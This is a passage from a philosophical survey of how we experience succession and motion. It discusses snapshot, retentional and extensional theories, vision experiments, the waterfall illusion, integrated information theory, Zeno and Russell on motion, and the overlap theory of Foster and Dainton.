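Some vision experiments seem to provide a stronger reason to reject retention. *Temporal experiences without the specious present* (Arstila 2017) appeals to work by the psychologist Vincent Di Lollo. In one experiment, people saw 24 of the 25 dots in a five-by-five grid and had to identify the missing one. Twelve dots appeared first, for between 10 and 200 milliseconds. A blank screen followed for 10 milliseconds, and then the other twelve dots appeared for 10 milliseconds. People made almost no errors when the first twelve dots stayed on for 80 milliseconds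 or less, but did much worse when they stayed on for longer. At 120 milliseconds, almost 80 per cent of the dots they got wrong came from the first display.

Di Lollo proposes that visual processing of a dot starts when the dot appears and takes roughly 100 milliseconds. The dot remains available to perception for that time, even if it has already left the screen. A dot that stays on the screen longer becomes unavailable as soon as it goes off. Arstila argues that this conflicts with any theory on which events pass gradually from the present into the just past. On such a theory, the availability of the first dots should depend on how long ago they went off, which was the same in every version of the experiment.

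The results count against the idea that earlier dots stay in view alongside later ones. But people could find the missing dot only by seeing all 24 dots together, and someone who sees twelve dots *followed by* twelve others doesn't see them together. So a modal retentionalist should expect people to fail when the first display lasts long enough for them to see two displays in succession, just as someone who hears one note and then another doesn't hear a chord. The retentionalist would still have to explain why people can't use the retained dots to work out the answer. Arstila also directs the results against extensionalists, but they have an easier reply. On their view, the part of the experience in which the person saw the first dots is over by the time the later dots appear, so the first dots should no longer be available.

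### The waterfall and the rock beside it

Arstila thinks that our experiences present only what is happening at an instant but can still present motion. The main evidence for this is the *waterfall illusion*. If you watch a waterfall for a while and then look at the rock beside it, the rock seems to move upwards without changing position. Robert Addams described the effect after visiting the Falls of Foyers near Loch Ness in 1834.

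Robin Le Poidevin suggests that two neural mechanisms explain the waterfall illusion, in which a stationary rock seems to move after you have watched a waterfall. The first detects motion, and can give us an impression of motion without any sense that something has changed position. He calls this *pure motion*. The second stores an object's positions in short-term memory and compares them. When you look at the rock, the first mechanism registers motion but the second finds no change of position. When you look at the waterfall, both register movement.

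Simon Prosser and Arstila have developed this idea into the *dynamic snapshot theory*. A static snapshot of a ball presents only where the ball is, while a dynamic snapshot also presents it as moving in a certain direction at a certain speed. Prosser compares this content to a vector, a quantity with both a size and a direction. If x(t) is the ball's position at time t, its velocity at t is the value that

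(x(t + h) − x(t)) / h

approaches as h shrinks towards zero. Whether the ball has a velocity at t therefore depends on where it is at other times. But something can *represent* a velocity at an instant. A speedometer's needle points to 50 at every instant of a steady drive, although the car must travel for some time before the instrument can measure its speed. McKenna (2020), in *Don’t Go Chasing Waterfalls*, cites the vision scientist Alan Johnston, who thinks that the visual system works in a similar way, by calculating motion over a period and representing the result at an instant.

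Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed that visual awareness is a series of static snapshots with motion "painted" on them. Dainton took them to mean that we don't really perceive motion. Ying argues that they meant we do, because they thought the steady firing of certain neurons during a snapshot represents a particular motion. On this reading, the snapshots are static only in that what we perceive, including the motion, stays constant while each one lasts.

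If dynamic snapshots exist, a durationless experience could present change, but premise (2) might still be true, because it denies only that such an experience presents *succession*. An experience of a ball as here and moving to the right doesn't present the ball as having been anywhere else, so it presents nothing as following anything. But the theory does threaten the extensionalist's reason for caring about the premise. If pure motion accounts for what it is like to watch a clock's second hand, we don't need an experience of succession to explain it.

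McKenna argues that pure motion alone gives us only something like motion, and that ordinary perception of motion also requires us to perceive a change of position over time. In the waterfall illusion, nobody who looks from the waterfall to the rock takes the rock to be moving as the water was. Part of the visual field seems to warp instead, and as we look around, the same distortion affects objects at different distances when they fall in that region.

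A dynamic snapshot theorist could reply that the rock looks odd because two mechanisms give conflicting results, whereas in ordinary cases their results agree. But if ordinary motion looks the way it does because the results agree about position, then change of position contributes to the experience. The theorist would then have to show that it can contribute without our experiencing the object first in one place and then in another.

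Jack Shardlow objects that even if we can experience motion without change of position, it doesn't follow that we can experience it without duration, since motion as we experience it seems to be a process that unfolds. In the waterfall illusion, the rock seemed to Addams to move without changing position, but it seemed to move for longer than an instant, so the illusion isn't an example of a durationless experience of motion.

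McKenna goes further and claims that we couldn't experience anything as moving, or as still, unless our experience continued through an interval. This is less convincing. A dynamic snapshot theorist can agree that the illusion lasts for several seconds, and say that it consists of a series of snapshots and that the rock seems to move in each one. The duration of an experience doesn't show that its briefest parts must present an interval.

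### From a moving hand to a second note

Even if pure motion explains how we see a moving ball, it may not explain how we hear one note follow another. When a singer slides smoothly from do up to re, her pitch has a rate of change at each instant, and a momentary experience could present that rate. If she instead sings do and then re as separate steady notes, the rate of change is zero during each note and undefined at the instant the pitch jumps. An experience that presents the current pitch and its rate of change would therefore present only whichever steady note was sounding. According to McKenna, Prosser himself doesn't think that his mechanism can account for sudden changes, such as a light going off.

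Besides appealing to vectors, Arstila thinks that we have separate mechanisms for different kinds of temporal experience, and that each can produce its kind in a "pure" form. People can sense that something in a scene has changed without knowing what or where, which he counts as pure change. More speculatively, he suggests that there is also pure succession. People can tell that two sounds only 2 milliseconds apart are not simultaneous, but they need a gap of about 30 milliseconds to tell which came first. Between these thresholds, he suggests, they experience succession without being aware of which sound came first.

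Another possibility is that people notice that the sounds aren't simultaneous but don't hear either of them follow the other. Even if Arstila is right about these cases, our listener hears more than a bare succession, because she hears *re* as following *do*. If her experience when *re* begins contained only *re* and a feeling that something has followed something, it would leave out which note came first. If we add that *re* has followed *do*, her experience presents *do* as earlier than *re*, and the theory becomes a version of retentionalism. He allows that hearing a melody may be an exception that requires working memory.

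The disagreement is also about whether temporal experience has a single source. Arstila points out that different temporal experiences have different time limits. We stop perceiving one event as causing another when the gap between them exceeds 100 to 150 milliseconds, but Dainton thinks we can hear one knock follow another up to half a second later. With a gap of 300 milliseconds, we would experience succession but not causation, and Arstila argues that a specious present of a single length can't explain both facts. But a believer in the specious present need not think that everything within it will seem causally connected, since causal impressions might have an additional, stricter requirement.

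McKenna thinks that our experience of time comes from whatever process underlies consciousness as a whole, partly because the idea of a vector makes little sense for a succession of thoughts, and partly because nobody has found a patient who has lost the experience of succession as L.M. lost the experience of motion. L.M. saw her tea as frozen but was aware that it stayed frozen for some time, and she used the timing of sounds to work out how nearby vehicles were moving. Farr takes motion blindness to show nearly the opposite, that temporal experience is a loose cluster of responses. L.M.'s case fits both views, because it shows that visual motion can be lost separately but not whether succession can.

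McKenna also notes that L.M. could still tell the speed and direction of high-contrast patterns when they moved slowly. This counts against the suggestion that her motion blindness resulted from a shortened specious present, which should have made slow movements the hardest to see.

### Lee's atomic experiences

Lee accepts that we experience succession, but he thinks how we do so depends mainly on how the brain processes information about time. He identifies experiences with neural states and processes, which always take some time. But the short duration of an atomic experience doesn't explain how it presents one thing as following another, because the experience isn't made up of shorter ones, such as an earlier experience of the note do and a later experience of the note re.

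Lee's *trace-integration argument* starts from an assumption common in cognitive psychology, that information about what we have just perceived can play a role in our thinking only if it is present together in some later representation. For example, if an adding machine that stores only a running total adds 2 and then 3, it holds the number 5, and we can't work out from that total which number came first. We would need some present record of the order. Similarly, if a listener can say that re followed do, her brain must have brought together traces of both notes. Lee takes this as a reason to think that a brief state containing such traces gives her the experience of succession.

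Extensionalists can accept that the listener needs such traces to report or remember what she heard, but they will deny that the traces are the basis of the hearing itself. On their view, the hearing may depend on the whole process that led to the traces. Lee needs to show either that an experience of succession includes only what the traces make available for thought, or that the brain can produce such an experience only through traces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that the brain probably combines traces but questions whether this is the only relevant kind of processing. Georg Northoff, for instance, connects temporal experience with slow waves of neural activity that extend through time.

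The encyclopedia also names Gerardo Viera among the argument's critics. McKenna describes Viera's view as pluralist because it gives different accounts of different temporal phenomena. A pluralist could accept that integrated traces are the basis of some temporal experiences but not all. That would limit Lee's argument, but premise (2) would still be false if even one experience of succession occurred at an instant.

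### Felt time in integrated information theory

Integrated information theory proposes in detail how a brief physical state could give rise to an experience of succession. In 2015, Tononi and Koch described consciousness as a succession of snapshots. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this description commits the theory to a version of the snapshot view. The encyclopedia also reports that Singhal, Mudumba and Srinivasan found this commitment puzzling, because the theory is supposed to start from how experience seems, and experience seems continuous. They proposed adding an axiom that every experience has temporal extension and direction.

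In *Why does time feel the way it does?*, Comolatti, Grasso and Tononi (2024) instead try to show how a single state of about 30 milliseconds could support an experience that feels like a succession lasting about 210 milliseconds. According to the theory, a physical system's *cause–effect structure* accounts for every aspect of its experience. This structure consists of all the ways the system's parts, in their current states, constrain the system's previous and next states, together with the overlaps between those constraints.

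Their model is a row of seven units, a to g, each of which is either on or off. Each unit connects more strongly to its neighbour on one side than to its neighbour on the other, which makes the row a *directed grid*. A separate series of units feeds the grid and works as a delay line, so a sound turns on g first, then f, then e, and so on. If each step takes 30 milliseconds, the row holds a trace of the last 7 × 30 = 210 milliseconds. In the state they analyse, g and d are on and the rest are off, which means that one sound has just occurred and another occurred three steps, or about 90 milliseconds, earlier.

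Comolatti and colleagues try to explain felt time through causal relations within the grid. They point out that the delay line alone is not enough, because it can represent time only for someone who already knows what time is like. Seven units form 2⁷ − 1 = 127 possible groups, of which 79 count as having irreducible causes and effects of their own. The researchers propose that such groups correspond to the *moments* we feel within the present, some as short as a single note and others as long as the whole melody we can hear at once.

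| Feature of felt moments | Corresponding feature of the grid | Example |
|---|---|---|
| They point away from the present | A group's cause and effect lie over different units | Group c–f has its cause over d–f and its effect over c–e |
| Longer moments include shorter ones | A larger group's cause or effect covers those of a smaller group | Group b–f includes c–f and b–e |
| Neighbouring moments overlap in a further moment | Two groups overlap in a third | Groups b–e and c–f overlap in c–e |
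| Neighbouring moments combine into a longer one | Two groups combine into a third | Groups b–e and c–f combine into b–f |

The account resembles retentionalism in that a short state supports an experience of a longer interval. It shares with the snapshot view the idea that a new experience arises at each tick of a clock. But each experience depends on roughly the last 30 milliseconds and is almost identical to its neighbours, so the experiences are not a row of separate frames. The account is also meant to answer the question that the comparison with a musical score left open. The direction is supposed to belong to the causal relations themselves, so nobody has to read the grid from right to left.

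A sceptic could still ask why those relations should feel like time. Many things have a directed order without seeming to pass, such as a row of grey patches from light to dark. Comolatti and colleagues hold that the four features in the table are necessary and sufficient for an experience of time, but their model shows only that a directed grid has matching features. To conclude that having these features amounts to feeling time pass, one must already accept that cause–effect structures account for experiences. They also conjecture that directed grids are the basis of felt time in the brain, and suggest looking for them in areas specialised for sound, speech and music.

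They don't think all consciousness involves felt time, and cite reports of experiences without temporal content during deep meditation and under psychedelic drugs. These reports are evidence against McKenna's claim that people never seem to go "timeless" the way they go blind. The reports aren't conclusive, because someone who remembers no passage of time may have felt it and forgotten.

Comolatti and colleagues predict that artificially activating units at the present end of a grid would make a person perceive something as happening now, and that activating units at the other end would make her perceive something as earlier. Extensionalists think that hearing do and hearing re are earlier and later parts of one experience, so it would be awkward for them if an experimenter could make someone hear a sound as just past without first making her hear it as present. They could reply that the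 stimulation had given her a false memory of a sound. The experimenter would then need a way to tell a retained sound from a remembered one, a distinction that critics of retention have asked for since Husserl.

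## Whether a series can have what none of its instants has

Premise (3) of the argument is that putting durationless experiences in order adds nothing that would supply an experience of succession. This doesn't follow just from the claim that no single experience presents succession, because a whole can have properties that none of its parts has. A hundred soldiers in the right places can surround a town, though no single soldier can. In other cases the arrangement makes no difference, as when a floor of white tiles is white whatever pattern they form. Whether premise (3) is true depends on whether experiencing a succession is more like surrounding a town or like being white.

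### An arrow that never moves at an instant

Zeno's paradox of the arrow relies on the same kind of inference. As Arntzenius (2000) sets out the paradox in *Are There Really Instantaneous Velocities?*, the arrow doesn't change its location at any instant, so it doesn't move at any time, and motion is therefore impossible.

Bertrand Russell agreed that nothing moves within an instant but denied that this makes motion impossible. He wrote in *The Principles of Mathematics*, as quoted in *Zeno's Arguments about Motion*, that motion "consists merely in the occupation of different places at different times", as long as the path is continuous. Philosophers call this the *at-at account* because an arrow moves by being at one place at one time and at another place at another time. There is no further event of passing from one place to the next, since no place on a continuous path has a next place.

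Velocity works similarly. Suppose an arrow's distance from the bow after t seconds is x = t² metres. After one second it is one metre away, but so is an arrow stuck in a post at that distance, so its position at that instant doesn't tell us how fast it is going. We have to compare its position at one second with its position a short time h later, and divide the difference by h:

((1 + h)² − 1) / h = (2h + h²) / h = 2 + h

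If h is a tenth of a second, the result is 2.1 metres per second, and if h is a hundredth, it is 2.01. If we instead compare with the arrow's position a tenth of a second earlier, it is 1.9. The results approach 2 as h shrinks towards zero, so the arrow's velocity at one second is 2 metres per second. We can't set h to zero, because that would mean dividing zero by zero. Russell concluded that velocity is nothing more than the limit of such quotients.

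Arntzenius compares the at-at account with two others. On the "impetus" theory, an arrow really has a velocity at each instant, and that velocity is connected only causally with where the arrow goes. The "no instants" theory avoids the paradox by denying that there are instants. Both have rough counterparts in the debate about experience. A dynamic snapshot is like an arrow with an impetus. Phillips thinks that longer stretches of experience are more basic than the instants within them, which is closer to the "no instants" theory. Russell's at-at account would be the most useful model for someone who believes in static snapshots, since it gets motion out of static positions alone.

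### How instants can add up to a second

Reid argued against Locke that the parts of a succession must have duration. If none of them did, he thought, the whole would be momentary and could contain no succession. This sounds right, because zeros add up to zero however many there are.

The philosopher of science Adolf Grünbaum answered a version of this argument that goes back to Zeno. An interval from a to b has length b − a, which we find from its endpoints, not by adding up the lengths of its points. We can add lengths if there are finitely many parts, or infinitely many that can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. But Georg Cantor proved that the instants in a second can't all be numbered this way, so the rule for addition doesn't apply to them. An interval can therefore have length although each of its points has none.

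The number of instants doesn't determine an interval's length either. If we pair each instant t in a one-second interval with the instant 2t in a two-second interval, we match all the instants in the two intervals one to one and in the same order. The intervals differ in length because the distances between their instants differ.

Any set of instants that we *can* list has a total length of zero. We can cover the first instant with an interval lasting half of a thousandth of a second, the second with one of a quarter of a thousandth, the third with an eighth, and so on. Together the intervals last no more than a thousandth of a second. We could have started with a millionth, or anything smaller, so the set's total length is smaller than every positive number.

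| Instants within one second | Does each have a next one? | Total length |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand evenly spaced instants | Yes, except the last | 0 |
| Every instant that is a fraction of a second from the start | No | 0 |
| Every instant | No | 1 second |

Any discrete series of strictly durationless experiences would fill no time, just like the thousand evenly spaced instants. There is a gap between each member and the next, and these gaps never overlap. Every gap contains an instant that is a rational number of seconds from the start. Since the rational numbers can be listed, so can the gaps, and therefore the members. Each member has zero duration, so the durations on the list add up to zero. A listener who had a thousand such experiences a second for an hour would have 3.6 million experiences but would be conscious for a total of zero seconds.

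A snapshot theorist can avoid this strange result by giving each snapshot a short duration, or by supposing there is a snapshot at every instant. Chuard (2020), in *Experiential holism in time*, leaves both possibilities open, since he describes the shortest parts of experience as very short and "perhaps even instantaneous".

Grünbaum's answer removes one possible reason for accepting premise (3). A stream of durationless experiences can have duration, because with a snapshot at every instant it would last as long as any other stream. But duration isn't enough for an experience of succession, as the hour hand shows.

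### From moving to experiencing motion

The arrow's motion is its being at different places at different times, so once we know where it is at every moment, we also know whether it is moving. But if we know which static experience someone has at every moment, it still seems reasonable to ask whether anything looks to her as if it is moving. A snapshot theorist may hold that her static experiences determine this too, but Russell's account of motion gives us no reason to believe it.

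Dainton's five spectators, who each glimpse one moment of a tennis match, don't show where the analogy between motion and experienced succession fails. If five arrows each existed for an instant, at five places in a row, nothing would have flown from the first place to the last. The at-at account of motion requires the same arrow to be at each place, and a snapshot theorist can likewise require the same person to have each momentary experience.

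Successive experiences don't add up to an experience of succession just because one person has them. Phillips (2018), in *Consciousness, Time, and Memory*, gives the example of someone who hears a robin early in the morning and a nightingale late in the evening but doesn't experience the two sounds as successive. Motion, by contrast, can be arbitrarily slow. An arrow that takes all day to travel a metre is still moving, but experiences whose contents change that slowly give us no impression of movement.

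We might add that the experiences must occur close together in time. Phillips calls this a natural suggestion but notes that most writers think closeness is obviously not enough, and some doubt that it is necessary. Tye, following Dainton, imagines that God freezes a listener and everything around her just as she finishes hearing re, then restarts everything five years later. Tye thinks she would hear mi follow re as usual. If he is right, experiences five years apart can belong together as closely as experiences with no gap between them.

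A snapshot theorist can explain the case of the frozen listener. Her brain is in the same state after the five years as before, including any fresh memory of the note re, so we should expect everything to seem the same to her. But this reply explains her experience by what she remembers rather than by the timing of her experiences, so it departs from the at-at account.

### Five notes on a flute

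Long before Russell, Hume gave an account of time on which the whole has something that none of its parts has. In *Of the other qualities of our ideas of space and time*, he says that five notes played on a flute give us the idea of time, although time is not a sixth impression heard along with them. The idea comes from the *manner* in which the notes appear, one after another.

He treats space in the same way. The sight of a table gives us the idea of extension, yet our senses convey only coloured points arranged in a certain manner, and no single indivisible point is extended. But Hume doesn't think arrangement can supply everything. If none of the points had colour or could be touched, he argues, we could have no idea of the whole, because "such as the parts are, such is the whole". So for Hume, a whole can have extension or succession when none of its parts does, as with surrounding a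 town, but it can't have colour unless its parts do, as with the whiteness of the floor.

Hume says that the mind "takes notice of the manner, in which the different sounds make their appearance". The five notes give someone the idea of time only because she is aware of their arrangement as well as the notes, whereas an arrow flies whether or not anyone notices its positions. A defender of premise (3) can accept that there is no sixth impression and still ask what this awareness consists in, because having experiences in a certain arrangement doesn't guarantee being aware of that arrangement.

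Hume's answer depends on when the noticing happens. If it happens as the fifth note sounds, the listener must still have the earlier notes in mind, which leads towards the retentional model or an appeal to memory. If the noticing is spread over all five notes, Hume is close to extensionalism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lorne Falkenstein reads Hume as holding that an idea of time represents time by being extended in time. Adrian Bardon thinks Hume's account ought to be the classic statement of extensionalism.

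Even on this reading, Hume has trouble explaining how a tune can have duration. He denied that anything we perceive is infinitely divisible, so a tune must consist of finitely many smallest parts. If those parts have no duration, as in the encyclopedia's interpretation, then the tune has no duration either. Grünbaum's answer can't help because it requires uncountably many parts.

### How a series of snapshots might seem like movement

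Chuard's theory is the most developed modern attempt to do without experiences of succession. It has a general part, which he calls *atomism*, and a part specifically about snapshots. Atomism is the view that very short experiences occur one after another, that a longer experience is simply a succession of them, and that the properties of the shorter experiences and the relations between them completely determine what the longer one is like.

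Chuard objects to the common complaint that an atomist reduces an experience to the "mere sum" of its parts. A house is more than a heap of bricks, but the bricks and their spatial relations still determine its height, its weight and the layout of its rooms. Bricks also affect one another, as when one supports another. Similarly, hearing one note might affect how the next sounds. Phillips thinks that a brief part of an experience can present a clock's second hand as moving only because it belongs to a longer experience of the movement. Chuard replies that the influence may come from earlier parts of the experience, some of which presented the hand in visibly different places, rather than from the whole.

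Snapshot theorists think that the shortest experiences are static, a claim atomism does not require, so they have to explain why we seem to see movement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Chuard's list of what contributes to this impression: the character of the snapshots, their order in time, the gradual transitions between their contents, our memories of earlier experiences, and our failure to detect small gaps and jumps.

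The second hand, which turns 6 degrees a second, illustrates how these might work together. Suppose that someone watching it has one snapshot every hundredth of a second. The hand turns only 0.06 of a degree between snapshots, well below the sixth of a degree we took earlier as the smallest difference we can see. She notices no jump, and the gaps are also too short to notice. Yet half a second later the hand has turned 3 degrees, and she has a fresh memory of where it was.

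The transitions are even more gradual when she looks at the hour hand, but what she remembers from half a second ago is indistinguishable from what she sees now, so she has no impression of movement. A snapshot theorist can therefore explain the contrast between the two hands without a specious present, by combining smooth transitions with a fresh memory of a visible difference.

Chuard claims only that we couldn't tell this series from an experience of succession, so he can accept premise (3) as it stands. But he also thinks that what it is like to seem to see movement "reduces to" the features of the series. On his view, the snapshots together supply an impression that no single snapshot has. Extensionalists want premise (3) to rule this out, so the two sides would still disagree even if both gave up the phrase "experience of succession".

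### The extensionalist's reply

Tye's objection to explaining experienced succession by memory is less serious than it looks. He argues that a listener can remember *do* followed by *re* only if she has already experienced *do* followed by *re*, which is what the memory was supposed to explain. Phillips replies that the memory theorist needs only a memory of *do*. On that theory, hearing *re* while remembering that one has just heard *do* is the experience of *do* followed by *re*, and any memory of the succession comes later.

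Phillips thinks a simpler objection, based on the clock's two hands, defeats the theory. We can know *that* the hour hand has moved by remembering where it was, and the theory cannot distinguish this knowledge from an experience of the movement.

Unlike the traditional memory theorist, Chuard can also appeal to smooth transitions and undetected gaps, but these don't explain enough. If we fail to notice the gaps between snapshots, our experience won't seem to have gaps in it. It doesn't follow that anything will seem to move, since a wall looks free of gaps too. The impression of movement would then have to come from the fresh memory, and Phillips's objection would apply again. Chuard's best response is that Phillips's example involves an old memory and a big difference between positions, whereas someone watching the second hand has a stream of very recent memories that differ only slightly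 from one another. It is hard to test by introspection whether that would be enough, because Chuard predicts that we couldn't tell.

The influence of earlier experiences on later ones doesn't obviously help him. Suppose hearing *do* changes the way *re* sounds. If *re* is now heard as following *do*, a single brief experience presents a succession, so premise (2) is false and the theory is a version of retentionalism. If *re* merely sounds a little brighter than it otherwise would, we still need to know why that would seem like succession.

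Some philosophers who reject extensionalism also think that static snapshots can't account for our impression of movement. Prosser (2017), in *Rethinking the Specious Present*, argues that we should give up the specious present, but he proposes dynamic snapshots instead of static ones. Hoerl (2017), in *On the view that we cannot perceive movement and change*, finds it puzzling that even opponents of the snapshot view call it intuitively appealing, when its central claim is that we never perceive anything moving.

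Dainton holds that a series of snapshots lacks co-consciousness. He thinks we can be aware of change only if each brief phase of a stream of consciousness is co-conscious with the phases next to it, and he regards this relation as basic. Chuard argues separately, in *Temporal Experiences and Their Parts*, that extensionalists have no credible way to distinguish an extended experience from a mere succession of its parts.

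### Why the cinema doesn't help

A film shows that static pictures can cause an impression of movement. It doesn't show that static *experiences* can, because the viewer never experiences the stills as still.

If we slowed the projector to one frame a second, the viewer would experience each frame as still and would see a series of pictures and no movement. But slowing the film also makes the jumps between frames obvious, and Chuard would expect obvious jumps to spoil the impression of movement, so this case doesn't refute the snapshot theory. The film at normal speed doesn't support the theory either, because we have no reason to think that its viewers are having static experiences.

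Hume notes that if you whirl a burning coal quickly, you see a circle of fire and no interval between one revolution and the next. A moving thing causes an experience of a stationary shape, which is the reverse of the cinema, where stationary pictures cause an experience of movement. We cannot work out the structure of the experience from the structure of its cause in either case.

The hypothesis that perception comes in frames is scientific and doesn't depend on the comparison with film. In a 2018 survey, White concluded that the evidence doesn't consistently support any particular frame length, although nobody has decisively refuted the hypothesis. He also thought frames would need to pass information to one another. A frame that carried information about the previous one might no longer be a static snapshot.

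### Would a denser series be enough?

It can seem that snapshots fail to make up an experience of succession only because there are too few of them. Russell said something similar about motion. Shores (2017) explains that, for Russell, instants seem to give us only "a succession of different immobilities" because we haven't properly grasped what mathematicians mean by a continuous series. He was right about motion. An arrow that occupied only a thousand places would jump from each to the next, but if it also occupies every place in between, it moves continuously.

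Filling in the gaps doesn't do the same for experience. If our experience forms a dense series, it does so both when we watch the hour hand and when we watch the second hand. Only the second hand gives us an impression of movement, so density can't explain the difference.

Adding experiences also multiplies the connections that need explaining. Suppose that the listener's experiences of do and re are isolated from each other. If we insert another experience halfway between them, we have two neighbouring pairs to connect instead of one. After ten rounds of inserting an experience between every pair of neighbours, we have 1,024. In a dense series, no experience has an immediate neighbour, but we can still ask what connects the listener's experience in one quarter of a second with her experience in the next. Dainton thinks that momentary experiences would lack the necessary combination however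 closely we packed them.

The French philosopher Henri Bergson complained that thinking of experience mathematically turns it into a "dust of instants". Gaston Bachelard accepted the description and replied that duration is a group of points "organized more or less coherently by a phenomenon of perspective". But a perspective is more than a set of points. An extensionalist will ask how a perspective can take in more than one instant, which adding more instants would not explain.

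The length of an interval and the motion of an arrow depend only on which instants there are, how far apart they are, and where the arrow is at each. Premise (3) therefore requires that the experienced togetherness of do and re depend on more than order and timing. The five spectators support this claim, since their glimpses could have the same order, timing and contents as one person's. But Chuard's theory already adds memory to order and timing, so to rule it out the extensionalist must also show that memory can't provide the togetherness. And if the togetherness comes from co-consciousness, which can connect experiences at different times, the extensionalist must explain why it couldn't connect durationless ones.

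## Experiences that take up time, and whether the argument applies to them too

Extensionalists say that the listener hears *re* following *do* because her hearings of *do* and *re* are successive parts of one experience. Many late nineteenth-century psychologists would have ruled this out, because they assumed that contents can belong to one whole of consciousness only if they are all present at some one time. The German psychologist William Stern, in *Psychische Präsenzzeit* (1897), called this assumption a dogma and thought it false, at least as a general rule. He compared a momentary cross-section of mental life to a specimen under a microscope. Neither is a natural unit, and a single point in the cross-section often gives no hint of the continuous structure to which it belongs.

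Stern's dogma amounts to the principle of simultaneous awareness, the claim that anyone aware of a succession must be aware of it at a single moment. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the principle has appealed to so many people because it offers a simple account of how an experience of succession differs from a succession of experiences. On this account, someone who experiences succession is aware of the earlier and later contents at once. We would then need no special account of how experience is unified over time, since unity at a single moment would be enough.

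Stern's most effective example uses the German words *rot* (red), *Ort* (place) and *Tor* (gate), which consist of the same three sounds in different orders. If someone grasps *rot* as a single word only because its three sounds are in her mind together, it is unclear how she tells it from *Ort* and *Tor*. Picturing the written word, whose letters she can take in all at once, wouldn't fully explain this, because small children and people who can't read hear the difference too.

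The example shows that simultaneity alone isn't enough, but it doesn't refute a retentional theorist, who can say that the three sounds are present together along with their order. Stern considered a similar suggestion, that the sounds fuse into a product that reflects their order but is complete at some moment. He dismissed it as a makeshift because it treats the word as something we assemble from three separate moments, and he thought careful self-observation reveals no such moments.

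Stern described a four-note melody in the same way. The notes come one after another within a single act of apprehension. We don't hear them all at once, and the first three don't linger until the fourth arrives. Wilhelm Wundt, one of the founders of experimental psychology, had held that we can directly compare two complex impressions only if each was in consciousness as a simultaneous whole. Stern answered, "As a whole, yes; as simultaneous, no." He called the stretch of time over which such an act can extend its *presence-time*.

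The American philosopher Charles Strong thought a unity with successive parts was a self-contradictory monstrosity. Stern replied that it depends on what we mean by a unity. If several hearings count as one act because they jointly produce a single apprehension, such as that of a tune, they needn't be simultaneous. But this condition is too easy to meet, because a detective's clues can jointly produce a single moment of recognition even if she found them over a week. Stern also granted that the final result of apprehending something must exist at some moment. Lee could accept all of this and say that the final result, which draws on traces of the earlier notes, is the experience of succession. Later extensionalists have therefore looked for a unity in the experience itself rather than in what it produces.

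Rejecting the principle of simultaneous awareness means only that an experience of succession *can* take up time. Extensionalists also hold that it must, as did Stern. He agreed with James that an act of consciousness might extend over time without our being aware of its extension, but he thought we could be directly aware of a stretch of time only if the content we were aware of was itself extended. He admitted that there seemed to be no way to prove this and said it was immediately evident, though retentional theorists do not find it so.

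### Hearing re only once

Stern didn't discuss how experiences could combine into a stream that lasts for hours if each can take in only a second or so. Russell discussed this question in 1915, and Foster and Dainton later developed his answer, the *overlap theory*.

Suppose that each of our singer's notes lasts 0.1 seconds, with 0.3 seconds of silence before the next, and that the listener's specious present lasts 0.5 seconds. Do and re then fit into one specious present, which runs from the start of do to the end of re. Re and mi fit into another, which starts 0.4 seconds later. So the listener has an experience [do-re] and an experience [re-mi].

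Both experiences contain a hearing of re. If these are two different hearings, she hears re twice, which is not what listening to a scale is like. An eight-note scale at this pace contains seven such pairs, so she would have fourteen hearings and would hear each of the six middle notes twice.

On the overlap theory, the experiences [do-re] and [re-mi] share a single event, the hearing of re. The listener therefore hears re only once, and hears it both as coming after do and as coming before mi.

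Without this sharing, a theory can imply that we experience the same event many times, as Broad's does. In *Scientific Thought*, he combined momentary acts of awareness with contents that extend over a short interval. If each act reaches back half a second, a flash that lasts a tenth of a second stays within reach of one act or another for 0.6 seconds, and infinitely many acts take it in. J. D. Mabbott objected that "nothing in my direct experience confirms this repetition". Retentional theorists who think that retained contents seem past can reply that the flash returns only as something just past. The objection is harder to answer for those who think all the contents seem equally present.

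The overlap theory also settles what happens with do and mi. Do ends 0.1 seconds after the singer begins, and mi doesn't start until 0.8 seconds, so no half-second includes any of both. Hearing do is co-conscious with hearing re, and hearing re is co-conscious with hearing mi, but hearing do isn't co-conscious with hearing mi. In other words, co-consciousness over time isn't *transitive*. If we write t(x) for the time at which a brief experience x occurs, and s for the length of the specious present, then x and y can be co-conscious only if

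|t(x) − t(y)| ≤ s

Here s is 0.5 seconds. *Re* begins 0.4 seconds after *do*, and *mi* begins 0.4 seconds after *re*, so *mi* begins 0.8 seconds after *do*. When *mi* sounds, the listener may well be aware of *do*, but only through memory, as Russell pointed out.

If co-consciousness were transitive, do and mi would be co-conscious, and so would every other pair of experiences in an unbroken stream. A person who had been awake for sixteen hours, or 144,000 steps of 0.4 seconds, would still be directly hearing the sound that woke her.

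### What joins one note to the next

Foster thought that both the notes as we hear them and our acts of awareness of them overlap. Dainton rejects the separate acts. On his "simple conception", a sound or a pain is conscious in itself, without an act of awareness directed at it. So he can't say that do and re belong together because one act takes in both. Instead, he says they are co-conscious, experienced together in the same basic way as a note and the sight of the singer at a single moment.

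According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Prosser finds this relation mysterious and can't tell what it should be like for experiences at different times to be co-conscious, unless short-term memory is just retaining the earlier one. One reply is that "co-consciousness" just names the familiar experience of one note belonging with the next. But Prosser doesn't deny that the notes seem to belong together. He doubts that they seem to do so *in virtue of a relation across time*, and it's hard to see how introspection could show that they do, since a retentional theorist would also expect the notes to seem together.

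Phillips responds differently, suggesting that co-consciousness might itself be a form of memory. By this he means a continuing acquaintance with the immediate past that couldn't exist without that past, rather than a present copy of the earlier experience. If he is right, Prosser's remark is no longer an objection, but Dainton's relation would be less distinctive than it looked. Phillips accepts this, and thinks that Dainton and Husserl may not disagree substantively.

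Oliver Rashbrook objects that Dainton treats co-consciousness at a time and co-consciousness over time as one relation when they are two. Dainton takes co-consciousness to be primitive, so Rashbrook thinks we can describe only its logical properties. These seem to differ in the two cases, since co-consciousness is transitive at a time but not over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies on Dainton's behalf that we also know what the relation is like, because we experience it.

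A more direct answer is that a single relation can be transitive among some things and not among others. Living within a mile of someone is transitive among the members of one household, because there is no distance between them, but it isn't transitive across a city. Similarly, if co-consciousness within a stream holds between any experiences no more than half a second apart, it will be transitive among simultaneous experiences but not among successive ones. The difference in logic that Rashbrook points to is what we should expect from one relation with a limited reach. Dainton still needs to explain why the limit falls where it does.

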